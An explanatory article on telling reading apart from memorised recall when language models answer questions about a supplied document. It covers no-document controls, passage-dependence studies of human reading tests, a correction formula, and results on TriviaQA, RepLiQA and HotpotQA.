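# Answering questions from a supplied document as a test of reading, not memorised facts

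## What does it mean to answer from a supplied document?

Context-conditional question answering means answering a question from a document supplied with it. School reading tests take this form, as does much office work with language models, such as pasting in a contract and asking for the notice period. Researchers have long used the task as a main way to judge how well a program understands language. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, warn that it can mislead when the program already knows many facts. An examiner can usually assume that students haven't seen the passage before. That assumption is unsafe for almost any published text when the model was trained on much of the public internet, and the model may answer correctly without using the passage.

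### Weights and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token, a word or fragment of a word, is to come next. To write a reply, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training repeatedly adjusts so that they fit the training text better. A model's size is its number of weights, so an 8B model has eight billion. The weights normally stay fixed after training, even as people use the model.

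Training a model to predict text also stores facts in its weights. A model predicts the word after "the capital of France is" more accurately if its weights somehow encode Paris. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Anthropic's tutorial for users of its Claude models, describes these stored facts as a side effect, since storing them was not the goal. What a model can state from its trained weights alone, with no document supplied, is usually called parametric knowledge.

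The context is the text a model receives as input when it is asked a question, including the instructions, the question and any document. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory", separate from the training data. Current flagship Claude models accept up to a million tokens, which Anthropic puts at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a thousand-word article takes up a tiny part of the available space.

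A fact in an answer can come from the weights or from the context, but the division isn't clean, because the weights do all the processing in either case. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) pairs trivia questions with documents. One of the questions is "Who was the female member of the pop duo Eurythmics?" The matching sentence names the two members, Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart, but doesn't state their sex. Anyone who answers from that sentence has to know already that Annie is usually a woman's name. Answering from a document therefore means taking the particular fact from the document and relying on the weights for vocabulary, grammar and common sense.

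The reply "Annie Lennox" looks the same whether the model took the name from the document or from its training. When researchers say a model is "reading" or "remembering", they are referring to where the fact came from, which they have to infer from the model's behaviour. Xia (2026) states in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* that the method measures how scores change when the experimenter adds or removes evidence, and does not claim to identify the hidden computation behind any one answer.

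### An attack that never happened

One way to prevent a model from answering from memory is to ask about something that no training text contains. *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) does this with articles that paid writers made up. One article, filed under cybersecurity news, is about the need for vigilance among teachers and other school staff. It reports that on October 15, 2023, a coordinated ransomware attack hit Greenfield University and exposed sensitive data on its students. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The accompanying question asks which incident on that date showed the part that insiders play in security breaches at educational institutions. The experimenters compare the model's reply with the reference answer, "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University."

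The attack is fictional, but a small private university called Greenfield does exist in Kaduna, Nigeria, and a model may well have learned facts about it in training. In slides on the dataset, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) allow real entities in the invented scenarios, as long as the scenarios don't contradict public information. The test still works because a document counts as unseen if its particular facts were not in the tested model's training data, and the particular fact here is the attack. Knowing where Greenfield University is, or how many students it has, doesn't help a model answer questions about what happened there on October 15, 2023.

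One question in the trivia collection is what solid CO2 is commonly called. The document that Joshi and colleagues print beside it has a sentence on the frozen form of CO2, "known as dry ice". Like the earlier task, this one has a short question and a text with a sentence that answers it. But any large model can answer the dry ice question closed-book (without a document). Asking it open-book, with the document supplied, gives the model a second way to reach an answer it could already give.

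The Greenfield question may not test reading in every model, however. A public paper printed the question and its answer in 2024, so a model trained on web text collected since then may have seen both and may be able to answer from memory. The presence of test documents, questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Whether a document is unseen therefore depends on the model, and what follows assumes a model trained before the article came out.

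### Four cases

When a model answers a question with a document supplied, the fact may or may not be in its weights, and the model may or may not read the document correctly. This gives four cases, if we assume for now that the document and the weights agree wherever both contain the fact.

| Fact in the weights? | Document read correctly? | Usual reply | What a right answer would show |
|---|---|---|---|
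| Yes | Yes | Right | Little, since either source would have been enough |
| Yes | No | Often right, from the weights | Recall, which a scorer may mistake for reading |
| No | Yes | Right | Use of the document |
| No | No | Wrong, or no answer | A lucky guess |

The person scoring the test sees only the reply, not which row of the table it came from. In the dry ice example, only the rows marked "yes" in the left-hand column apply, and both usually produce the answer "dry ice", so a model that ignored the document would score as well as one that read it carefully. In the Greenfield example, only the rows marked "no" apply. A model that finds the relevant sentence can name the university, while one that doesn't will name something else or give up. Using an invented article removes the cases in which a right answer doesn't show whether the model read the document.

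The obvious way to find out which rows apply to a question is to ask the same model again without the document. This is called the no-document control. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, base their definitions on it. Knowledge is "known" to a model if the model answers the question correctly without context, and "unknown" otherwise. By this definition, a lucky guess counts as known, and a fact that the model would have produced under a different wording counts as unknown. Still, anyone can apply the definition without examining the model's internals.

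The Greenfield question mentions security breaches and educational institutions, so a model without the article could guess "a ransomware attack on a university" and get most of the answer's words, though not the one that matters. The credit it receives depends on the metric. Exact match gives credit only if the reply is identical to the reference answer. Token recall measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Token F1 also penalises extra words, so a long reply can't score well just by including everything.

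"Read correctly" also covers several steps. Xia lists ways a model's use of evidence can fail: it may miss the relevant passage, find only part of what it needs, settle on a distracting passage, fail to combine several passages, or find the right material but give the wrong form of answer. In the Greenfield article, that last failure might be a reply that gives the stolen student data when the question was about the incident. An experimenter who wants to remove the search step can supply an oracle passage, one chosen because it is supposed to contain the evidence for the answer. Here, that would be the single paragraph on the attack instead of the whole article. If the model succeeds with the paragraph but fails with the article, the trouble was probably in finding the relevant sentence.

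A document can also contradict what is stored in a model's weights. If someone edits the chemistry text so that it calls solid CO2 "white frost", the edit creates a knowledge conflict, which makes wrong answers ambiguous as well. A model that replies "dry ice" may have overlooked the sentence or, as Basmov and colleagues point out, may have understood the text and answered from parametric knowledge anyway. They therefore treat understanding the text as a separate requirement from being context-faithful, which means answering by what is in the document, whatever the model could have recalled. The Greenfield article avoids this difficulty too, since a model with no parametric knowledge of the attack has nothing that could conflict with the text.

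Being faithful to a document sometimes means giving no answer. If a user asked how much ransom Greenfield paid, and the article gave no sum, the question would be unanswerable. The right response is to abstain, which means replying that the document does not give the answer. Monteiro and colleagues include such questions on purpose, and instruct the models to output the single word "UNANSWERABLE" when the text does not contain the answer. A program built to predict likely text can instead produce a plausible figure, which would mislead the user.

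### Questions about the world and questions about the text

Some questions have an answer whether or not anyone supplies a document. Shaier and colleagues give the example "Who is the current president?" A newspaper article may contain the answer, but the question is about the world, and the article only supplements information the model may already have. Other questions, such as what the narrator meant by a certain remark, are about the text itself and make no sense without it. Existing datasets differ in which kind they contain. Shaier and colleagues ran their own experiments only on questions about the world, because those still make sense without the document and can therefore reveal parametric knowledge.

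A question about a text rules out recall only when the text is unfamiliar to the model. A large model may do well when asked what Ishmael means by some remark in *Moby-Dick*, even without a copy of the novel, because it trained on the book and on a century of commentary. The claim that a model cannot answer questions about a text without having the text in its context is therefore a little too strong.

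The Greenfield question is worded as a question about the world. It gives a date and asks what happened, without mentioning an article. But the attack it asks about exists only in the article, so in practice it works like a question about the text. Because the wording stands on its own, an experimenter can ask the identical question with and without the article, which would make no sense for "what did the narrator mean?" Because the attack is invented, attempts to answer the question without the article should fail.

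The distinction also affects what counts as correct. "Who is the current president?" has a true answer, which will differ from the one in an old newspaper. A user who wants the facts and a user who wants to know what the newspaper said can type the same question and need different replies. Adding "according to this article" makes clear which is meant, but people often leave it out. Shaier and colleagues argue that a relevant context should always take priority over parametric knowledge, because the world keeps changing. That rule is sensible for a current document from a trustworthy source but riskier for a text of unknown origin.

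### Where the text is new

If a model answers "dry ice" and solid CO2 is indeed dry ice, the person asking doesn't need to care whether the answer came from the document or from memory. The source matters when someone takes a high score on such questions as evidence of how the model will do on documents it has never seen. If the model earned that score by recalling familiar material, recall won't help it with the new documents.

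People often use models to answer questions about material that is new to the model. In a post about their dataset, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) compared asking who proved Fermat's Last Theorem with asking about a particular company's parental leave policy. Any large model can answer that Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, but the leave policy is in a staff handbook that was probably never on the public web. A model also can't have learned about a contract drafted last week or this morning's news, because neither existed when its training ended.

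A model that answers from recall in these settings can give advice that sounds reasonable but is wrong. The slides by Monteiro and colleagues describe a technical support case in which a network interface is down. The company's incident logs and product documents point to a software fault, which is fixed by rebooting the interface and updating the driver. A model that ignores them and answers from its weights might diagnose a hardware fault and recommend a new router. That could be decent advice for routers in general, but it is wrong for this one, and the user would have trouble noticing because they asked without knowing the answer.

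Some systems depend on the model answering from the supplied text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question and places them in the context, and the model writes its answer from them. Basmov and colleagues explain that this approach assumes the supplied text is more authoritative or up to date than the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what is stored in its weights. If the model answers from its weights anyway, the search serves no purpose. In claim verification, where a model checks a statement against a source, the harm is harder to spot. A model with a mistaken fact in its weights may accept a false statement that the source contradicts.

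Most real tasks draw on both the supplied document and what the model learned in training. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give the example of analysing financial reports, where the figures have to come from the report but knowing what an operating margin is comes from training. They still test closed-book recall and faithfulness to a supplied document separately, because a model that does well at one may struggle with the other. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) tests only recall, and models take it without outside aid. A company choosing a model to answer questions about its own incident logs would learn little from that score, because it needs to know how well the model answers questions about text like the Greenfield article.

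## How can reading be told apart from recall when both give the right answer?

Psychologists studying school tests used the no-document control long before language models existed. They gave people the comprehension questions without the passages and compared their scores with those expected from guessing. *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension* (Liang, 2019) traces the issue back to the 1930s. People could answer many comprehension questions without the passage, using memory as well as other methods.

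### Comprehension questions without the passage

In an early study that Liang reviews, Preston (1964) gave 128 college freshmen 30 five-option questions without the passages. They averaged 8.34 correct answers, slightly more than the 6 expected from blind guessing. Tuinman's much larger study of 1973–74 tested 9,451 pupils in grades 4 to 6 on five major standardised reading tests. Without the passages, the pupils averaged between 32% and 50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

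Tuinman also proposed a passage dependence index for single questions. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the share of pupils who answer correctly without the passage to the share who answer correctly with it. A question that 40% answer correctly without the passage and 80% with it has an index of 0.5. The index is 1 if nobody can answer correctly without the passage and 0 if the passage makes no difference.

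The most disputed case is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz and colleagues tested 61 undergraduates, some with the passages and some without. Part of the group without passages got 15 minutes of coaching first, but even the uncoached students in that group scored well above chance. Students with higher verbal SAT scores also did better without the passages, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the task largely measures things other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin argued against this conclusion in 1994, and Katz's group defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. The correlation with verbal scores seems weaker evidence for it than the above-chance results, because good readers tend to know more and reason better about questions. They would probably do better without the passages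 even if the complete test measured reading well.

The College Board, which runs the exam, had already checked a revised version before Freedle and Kostin replied. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, accepted that people can answer some questions without the passages even on carefully built tests. According to Education Week (1994), Powers and Wilson gave 350 high school juniors the questions alone and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who took the full test. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the students with passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999), judged more than 60% of the questions flawed.

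Clinicians use another of these tests, the Nelson–Denny, to help diagnose reading disorders in adults. Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013), in *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, gave 115 undergraduates its 38 five-option questions without the passages. The students averaged 16 to 17 right, where guessing would give about 8. Those who scored above 120 on a verbal comprehension scale got 18 or 19, and those at 100 or below got 13 or 14. An examiner therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting the same number from everyone's, because people with more knowledge and verbal skill can answer more of the questions without the passages.

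A study by Keenan and Betjemann, also in Liang's review, found that children with a reading disability did as well as other children on questions that people could answer without the passage, and did worse only on questions that required it. A test made up of questions answerable without the passage could therefore miss the reading difficulty it was meant to detect.

It is less clear how people manage without the passages. Powers and Leung (1995) had test takers fill in a checklist of strategies and found that they relied mostly on reasoning. Cheng and Gao, studying a Chinese college English test in 2002, found that the most common strategy was to work out the missing passage's theme from all its questions and answer options together. The 1999 SAT study instead credited outside knowledge, though it counted skill at multiple-choice tests as part of that. A no-document score therefore mixes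 recall with inference and luck, which is harmless if the experimenter only wants to know what the document added, but matters more if someone reports the score as a measure of parametric knowledge.

Sparfeldt and colleagues (2012) gave 764 fourth graders questions from an international reading test, with or without the texts. Without the texts, the children did no better than chance on questions about two fictional stories, but beat chance on questions about an informational text. This makes sense because a child can't guess what an invented character did next.

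### Machine readers in 2018 and since

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) brought the control to machine reading in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* and complained that papers introducing datasets often left it out. The programs of the time were small neural networks trained separately on each dataset. Kaushik and Lipton made two altered copies of each dataset. In the question-only copy, they replaced the passage with gibberish and scattered the candidate answers through it where the task needed them. In the passage-only copy, they kept the passage and its answer but assigned a random question.

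Some of the damaged copies were hardly more difficult than the originals. One dataset paired passages from children's books with sentences that each had a missing word. When the missing word was a verb, a program scored 55.7% with only the question and 52.5% when it also had the passage. On one of the 20 artificial tasks called bAbI, the scores were 91% with the question alone and 93% with the full material. The passage made a much bigger difference for CNN news stories, where the scores were 25.6% with the question alone and 77.8% on the full task. In that dataset, placeholders replaced all the names, so a program couldn't use what it had learned about particular people.

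SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions on short passages, came out best. The question-only program scored an F1 of 4.0, against 79.1 with the real passages. Kaushik and Lipton took this as a sign of careful design, which was reasonable for the programs they had. The question-only copy still contained the right answer, among random words and the answers to other questions, but a small program had little knowledge to help pick it out. Current language models have trained on far more text, so we can infer almost nothing from the 4.0 about how much of SQuAD they could answer without the passages.

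Because the programs of 2018 had learned mostly from the dataset itself, the control mainly detected regularities in how people had written the questions. *STARC* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a model trained on general text before it learned the task, answered nearly half the questions in RACE, a set of school exam questions, correctly without seeing the passage. When it saw only the answer options, it got 40% right. The fourth graders in the Sparfeldt study never beat chance from the options alone, so a trained program can evidently use cues that children don't notice.

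The control now takes much less work to run, because no model has to be retrained. It also catches more, because a large model may have learned the fact itself as well as the habits of question writers. Test makers have started to use these models too. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* describes using them to screen 79 school reading questions for ones that can be answered without the passage.

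### Correcting a score for what the model already knew

With both scores in hand, some simple algebra gives an estimate of reading. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions without the document. Suppose also that it still gets all of those right when the document is there, and that it gets a share r of the remaining questions right by reading. Its open-book score S is then

S = k + (1 − k)r

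and solving for r gives

r = (S − k) / (1 − k).

A hypothetical model scores 60% closed-book and 90% open-book. The document raised its score by 30 points out of a possible 40, so r is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A second hypothetical model scores 20% closed-book and 80% open-book, a gain of 60 points out of a possible 80, so its r is also 0.75. The first model's open-book score is higher only because it knew more of the answers without the document.

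Tuinman's index would give these two models different scores, 0.33 and 0.75, because it divides the same gain by S instead of 1 − k. The index measures the share of right answers that depended on the document. The correction measures the share of previously unknown answers that the model got from the document, which is closer to what most people mean by reading ability.

The formula gives the true reading rate even when a model guesses, provided it guesses equally well with and without the document. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions from memory and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its closed-book score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 0.55. With the document, suppose it reads successfully on 80% of the questions it can't answer from memory and guesses on the others. Its score is then 0.40 + 0.60 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25), or 0.91. The formula gives 0.36/0.45, or 0.80, which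 is the true reading rate. But a document often makes guessing easier, because it shows which names are candidates, and the formula then counts the better guesses as reading.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a document never makes the model lose an answer it already had. Suppose the closed-book score is 60% and the open-book score is 50%. Then r is −0.10/0.40, or −0.25, which can't be the share of questions the model read successfully. Unless the closed-book score was a fluke, the document must have made the model lose answers, perhaps because it contained a distracting name or contradicted the answer key. The model may still have gained some answers by reading. If there were 100 questions and it lost 15 of the 60 answers it knew, it would have 45 left, and a total of 50 would mean that reading supplied 5 of the 40 it didn't know. A positive r can hide losses too, but an experimenter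 who keeps the result for each question, and not only the two totals, can count the losses and gains directly.

The closed-book score can also be too low, because some models decline to answer factual questions when they have no source. If the model with 60% of the answers in its weights declined half the time and scored 30%, but still got 90% with the document, r would be 0.86 instead of 0.75. The closed-book prompt should therefore ask for a best guess.

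When k is large, a few chance answers can change r a lot. On 200 questions, a model that scores 95% closed-book and 97% open-book has an r of 0.40, and two more right open-book answers would raise it to 0.60. The correction therefore can't make a test of famous facts, like the frozen CO2 question, reliable once models know nearly all of them. Whatever the value of k, r describes only the questions the model didn't know, which are probably about more obscure subjects. Applying r to the other questions assumes that the model reads equally well about familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

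### Four versions of the same question

The correction assumes that a perfect reader would score 100%. Such a reader would often score lower, because the document may not settle every question and the answer key may reject good replies. Xia replaces the 100% with a measured reference and adds conditions to find out where reading goes wrong. Xia gives the same model each question four times: with no evidence, with the full document, with passages retrieved by a search program, and with only the oracle passages.

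If a model fails even with the oracle passages, either it can't work out the answer from them, it words the answer badly, or the experimenter chose incomplete passages. If it succeeds with those passages but fails with the full document, it probably has trouble finding the evidence, as in the Greenfield example. If it succeeds with the full document but fails with the search results, the search probably left out something the model needed. The no-evidence score is the baseline for all three conditions.

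Xia combines the scores into a ratio, in which c stands for either the full document or the retrieved passages:

(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no).

A value of 1 means that the model benefited as much from, say, the full document as from the oracle passages alone. A value of 0 means that it scored the same as with no evidence. The value can go above 1 because a full document may contain helpful sentences that the oracle passages leave out, and it can go below 0 when the added text lowers the score. If the oracle passages don't improve on the no-evidence score, the denominator is zero or negative and the ratio can't be interpreted.

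Xia ran this on five openly available models with 8 to 24 billion weights. One dataset was synthetic, with made-up facts inserted in texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. Two others, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, had questions that require facts from more than one passage. The table gives average F1 (from 0 to 1) for the synthetic set and HotpotQA.

| Model | Dataset | No evidence | Full document | Retrieved | Oracle |
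|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.729 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Gemma3-12B | Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B | Synthetic | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | Synthetic | 0.022 | 0.621 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Llama3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.282 | 0.649 | 0.552 | 0.761 |
| Gemma3-12B | HotpotQA | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |
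| Qwen2.5-14B | HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | HotpotQA | 0.352 | 0.744 | 0.592 | 0.830 |

In the no-evidence column, where the models had no document, scores are nearly zero for the made-up facts but between 0.24 and 0.35 for HotpotQA. Those HotpotQA points would count as reading in an ordinary open-book test. The corrected score also depends on whether the model's gain is compared with a perfect score or with its score on the oracle passages. For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, the simple correction uses a perfect score and gives (0.733 − 0.241)/(1 − 0.241), or 0.65, though this is only approximate because F1 gives partial credit. Xia's ratio uses the oracle passages and gives 0.94 on the same averages. The model gained nearly as much from the full text as from the oracle passages, but even with those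 passages it scored well below 1.

On both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, every model did better with the full text than with the retrieved passages. The search program picked three chunks by the words they shared with the question, which is a poor way to find the second fact in a two-step question. If someone asks where the director of a certain film went to university, the passage on the director's education may not mention the film. Better search with 16 chunks raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.590 to as much as 0.663, still below its 0.733 with the full text.

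In the synthetic results, by contrast, scores are much lower for the full text than for the retrieved passages. Xia takes this as a failure to find and use evidence in a long input, but the models may have received only the last 5,000 tokens or so. In a further run on 3,200 synthetic examples, Qwen2.5-14B's ratio for the full text was 0.999 at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B had almost the same ratios at the two longest lengths. Such a cutoff would explain why, from 8,000 tokens on, the ratio roughly halves whenever the text doubles. It would also explain why the position of the evidence matters. At 32,000 tokens, both Qwen models had a ratio of 1.000 when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, about half that in the tenth before, and close to zero anywhere earlier.

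Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens and left the longest texts out of the main comparison to avoid cutting them off, so truncation may not be the cause. But the score is the same whether the model failed to read the document or never received it. Asking the models to repeat the first line of their input would be an easy check.

HotpotQA also produced some invalid denominators. Xia sorted its questions into 38 groups, and in 9 or 10 of them the oracle passages didn't help the Qwen and Gemma models at all. These were all groups of comparison questions, on which the models averaged about 0.7 or more without evidence. A comparison question often names both candidates, so a guess has a good chance of being right. Leaving these groups out is reasonable, but the ratio then covers only the questions where evidence helps, so Xia also reports the plain scores for all questions.

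### Dropping the questions a model already knows

An experimenter can also discard the questions a model can answer without the source, rather than correct for them, and score the model on the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *GACC-Bench*, a test of how well models condense long texts. They gave each question to four models without the source and dropped it if any of them answered correctly. They also required correct answers across repeated attempts with the full source. This second rule helps attribute later failures to the condensing, but it would ruin a test of reading because it removes questions that models get wrong even with the source.

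The filter has to use real answers from the model under test. For *OenoBench*, a set of questions about wine, Khudov (2026) instead had a panel of three models judge whether questions were answerable from general knowledge. The panel classed about 83% of a sample as answerable. A human reviewer could answer only about 12% without the source, and the two sets of verdicts agreed no better than chance. Khudov concludes that the panel overstates how much is general knowledge, but the models may have been able to answer more of the questions from memory than the reviewer could. Neither the panel's verdicts nor the reviewer's show which answers a particular model has in its weights.

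Even with real answers, one closed-book run is not enough, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, suppose the model always knows 400 of the answers, never knows 300, and gets each of the other 300 right half the time. In a single run it answers about 550 correctly, and the experimenter drops those. The remaining 450 or so "unknown" questions include about 150 that the model gets right half the time. If the experimenter then supplies documents and the model ignores them, it will still answer about 75 of the 450 correctly, and this 17% could be mistaken for reading.

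The 550 "known" questions produce the opposite error. They also include 150 half-known ones, and the model will miss about 75 of those on a second run. Its score on the "known" questions falls from 100% to 86%, a drop that could be wrongly blamed on the documents. This is regression to the mean, which happens because any group picked for an extreme result on one noisy measurement will look less extreme on the next.

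Repeating the run fixes most of this. If the experimenter drops every question that the model gets right in any of five runs, only about 9 of the 300 half-known questions should remain. Alternatively, the experimenter can filter once, run a fresh no-document control on the remaining questions, and use that score as k in the correction. In the example, k would be 0.17, so an open-book score of 75% would give an r of 0.70. Many experimenters set their models to always choose the most likely next token, so repeated runs give identical replies. This hides the noise, but a small change in wording may still change the answer, so it is better to reword the question between runs than to repeat it.

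An experimenter who has the training data can compare each test item with the training items and drop any test item that looks too similar. Because this filter doesn't use the model's answers, it avoids regression to the mean. It also gives every model trained on the same data the same set of questions. But similarity is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. If a training text states the needed fact in words quite unlike the test question, the filter will miss it. The filter may also drop a question whose wording is familiar but whose answer is new. Few outsiders have a commercial model's training data, but anyone who can send the model a question can run the no-document control.

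## What does TriviaQA measure, with and without its documents?

TriviaQA, the source of the dry ice and Eurythmics questions, began as a test of reading. In SQuAD and similar datasets, paid workers wrote questions about passages chosen in advance. Joshi and colleagues thought this biased the questions, so they took existing questions and then looked for documents. This made the test harder for the programs of 2017, but also allowed later models to pass without the documents.

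### Questions first, documents second

Joshi and colleagues collected questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They searched Bing for each question and downloaded the top ten results, leaving out the quiz sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address. They also used a program that spots names in a question and finds the matching Wikipedia articles. They then removed every document that didn't contain the answer as a string of characters. This left 95,956 questions and 662,659 documents, averaging about 2,900 words each.

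Matching strings takes much less work than having a person check each document, but it keeps some documents that don't contain enough information to answer the question. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that only describes the film as a 1961 war film by J. Lee Thompson passes the filter because it contains the title, even though it doesn't mention the campaign. To see how common this was, Joshi and colleagues asked a person to answer 986 questions from the Wikipedia articles and 1,345 from the web pages. The Wikipedia articles contained enough information for 79.7% of their questions, and the web pages for 75.4% of theirs. Someone who relied on the Wikipedia articles alone would score about 80% at best.

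TriviaQA's questions were harder than SQuAD's. In a sample, 69% had a different sentence structure from the evidence, and 40% required information from several sentences, over three times the share in SQuAD. A neural network that scored 68% on SQuAD scored 40% on TriviaQA.

People write quiz questions for contestants who have no document, so each question has to make sense on its own, and at least some contestants should have heard of the answer. Many questions also give several clues. One asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City. A contestant who recognises any one of these clues can answer Brigham Young.

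The string filter also made recall easier, because it kept only questions whose answers appear on public web pages or in Wikipedia, and language models train on this sort of text. In a sample of 200, nearly 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. The models' training data may also include the quiz sites that Joshi and colleagues excluded from the evidence.

### How it became a closed-book test

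Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used TriviaQA's questions without its documents. They took T5, a family of Google models trained to fill in gaps in web text, and trained it further on questions paired with answers. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams for which students have to memorise the material. The 11B version scored 50.1% on TriviaQA. Extra training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised this to 60.5%. T5 scored higher without the documents than the 2017 network that used them.

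*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, dropped the extra training on questions as well. GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no solved examples in its prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The best system that searched for documents, which was trained for the task and had 21 million to choose from, also scored 68.0%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's Gopher models, used closed-book TriviaQA to estimate how much factual knowledge the weights held.

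A closed-book score is the share of questions that a model answers acceptably under a particular prompt and marking rule. It can change a lot while the model's weights stay the same. A 7.1B model in the Gopher study scored 19.9% with no solved examples and 36.1% with 64. The examples presumably taught it little about the facts in the test, but they showed it what sort of answer to give.

Marking also lowers models' scores by rejecting some correct answers. *Scaling Language Models* notes that Gopher often added information to a correct answer and got no credit. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 T5 answers that automatic marking had rejected on a different set of questions, and found 40 of them acceptable. One of the 40 gave an actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, where the answer key had Kate Mulgrew.

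A model can also have a fact in its weights and fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to just before the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

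By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them unless they wrote out some reasoning first. The difference is partly due to the definitions, since a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either storage task, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Still, the storage tasks show that a text on the right subject can prompt a model to give an answer that isn't in the text. A TriviaQA document might have the same effect. If so, even a higher score with the document would partly reflect better recall.

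### When the document lowers the score

In 2024, Monteiro and colleagues ran six models on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, with and without the documents, and did the same with their invented articles. The table gives their scores in percent. GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship at the time, the Llama models are from Meta, and the Mistral models are from the French company Mistral.

| Model | TriviaQA exact match, with document | TriviaQA exact match, without | TriviaQA token recall, with document | TriviaQA token recall, without | RepLiQA exact match, with document | RepLiQA exact match, without |
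|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 93.0 | 25.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 77.7 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1 | 33.5 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 17.4 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 37.4 | 27.8 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Small | 32.8 | 58.4 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 16.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.8 | 8.2 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The correction from the previous section, r = (S − k) / (1 − k), gives a sensible-looking result for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA:

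r = (0.601 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.40.

For GPT-4o it gives

r = (0.769 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.864) = −0.70.

GPT-4o's score fell by 9.5 points when it received the document, and there are at least three possible reasons.

One is the instruction to reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the document lacks the answer, which applied to TriviaQA too. According to the 2017 check, that is the correct reply for about a fifth of the Wikipedia questions, but it counts as wrong under TriviaQA's answer key. A model that read perfectly and always followed the instruction would therefore score about 80%. GPT-4o scored close to that with the document (76.9%) and above it from memory (86.4%). The correction assumes a ceiling of 100%, which is far too high here, but replacing it with 79.7% makes the denominator negative. The −0.70 is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well GPT-4o reads.

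Monteiro and colleagues suspect that the documents distract the model. A long article can contain many names of the right kind, any of which might displace an answer the model would have remembered. Joshi and colleagues saw this in their 2017 network when a question asked in which television series Rebecca Front plays Chief Superintendent Innocent, and the document described all her roles. GPT-4o reads far better than that network, but its documents were just as crowded with possible answers.

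The document can also change the form of the answer. With the document, Mistral Small's exact match fell from 58.4% to 32.8%, while its token recall rose from 80.9% to 84.3%. The model gave more of the right words but added others around them. The correction for this model is −0.62 by exact match and +0.18 by token recall, so its sign depends on the metric.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much extra words can lower F1. Given the SQuAD passages, Qwen3-4B scored an F1 of 22.6. When it was told to output only the answer, its F1 rose to 71.1, although its token recall was slightly lower. But Monteiro and colleagues asked for short answers in both conditions, and GPT-4o mostly complied. Its token recall also fell, by 6.2 points, so extra words can't explain the whole loss.

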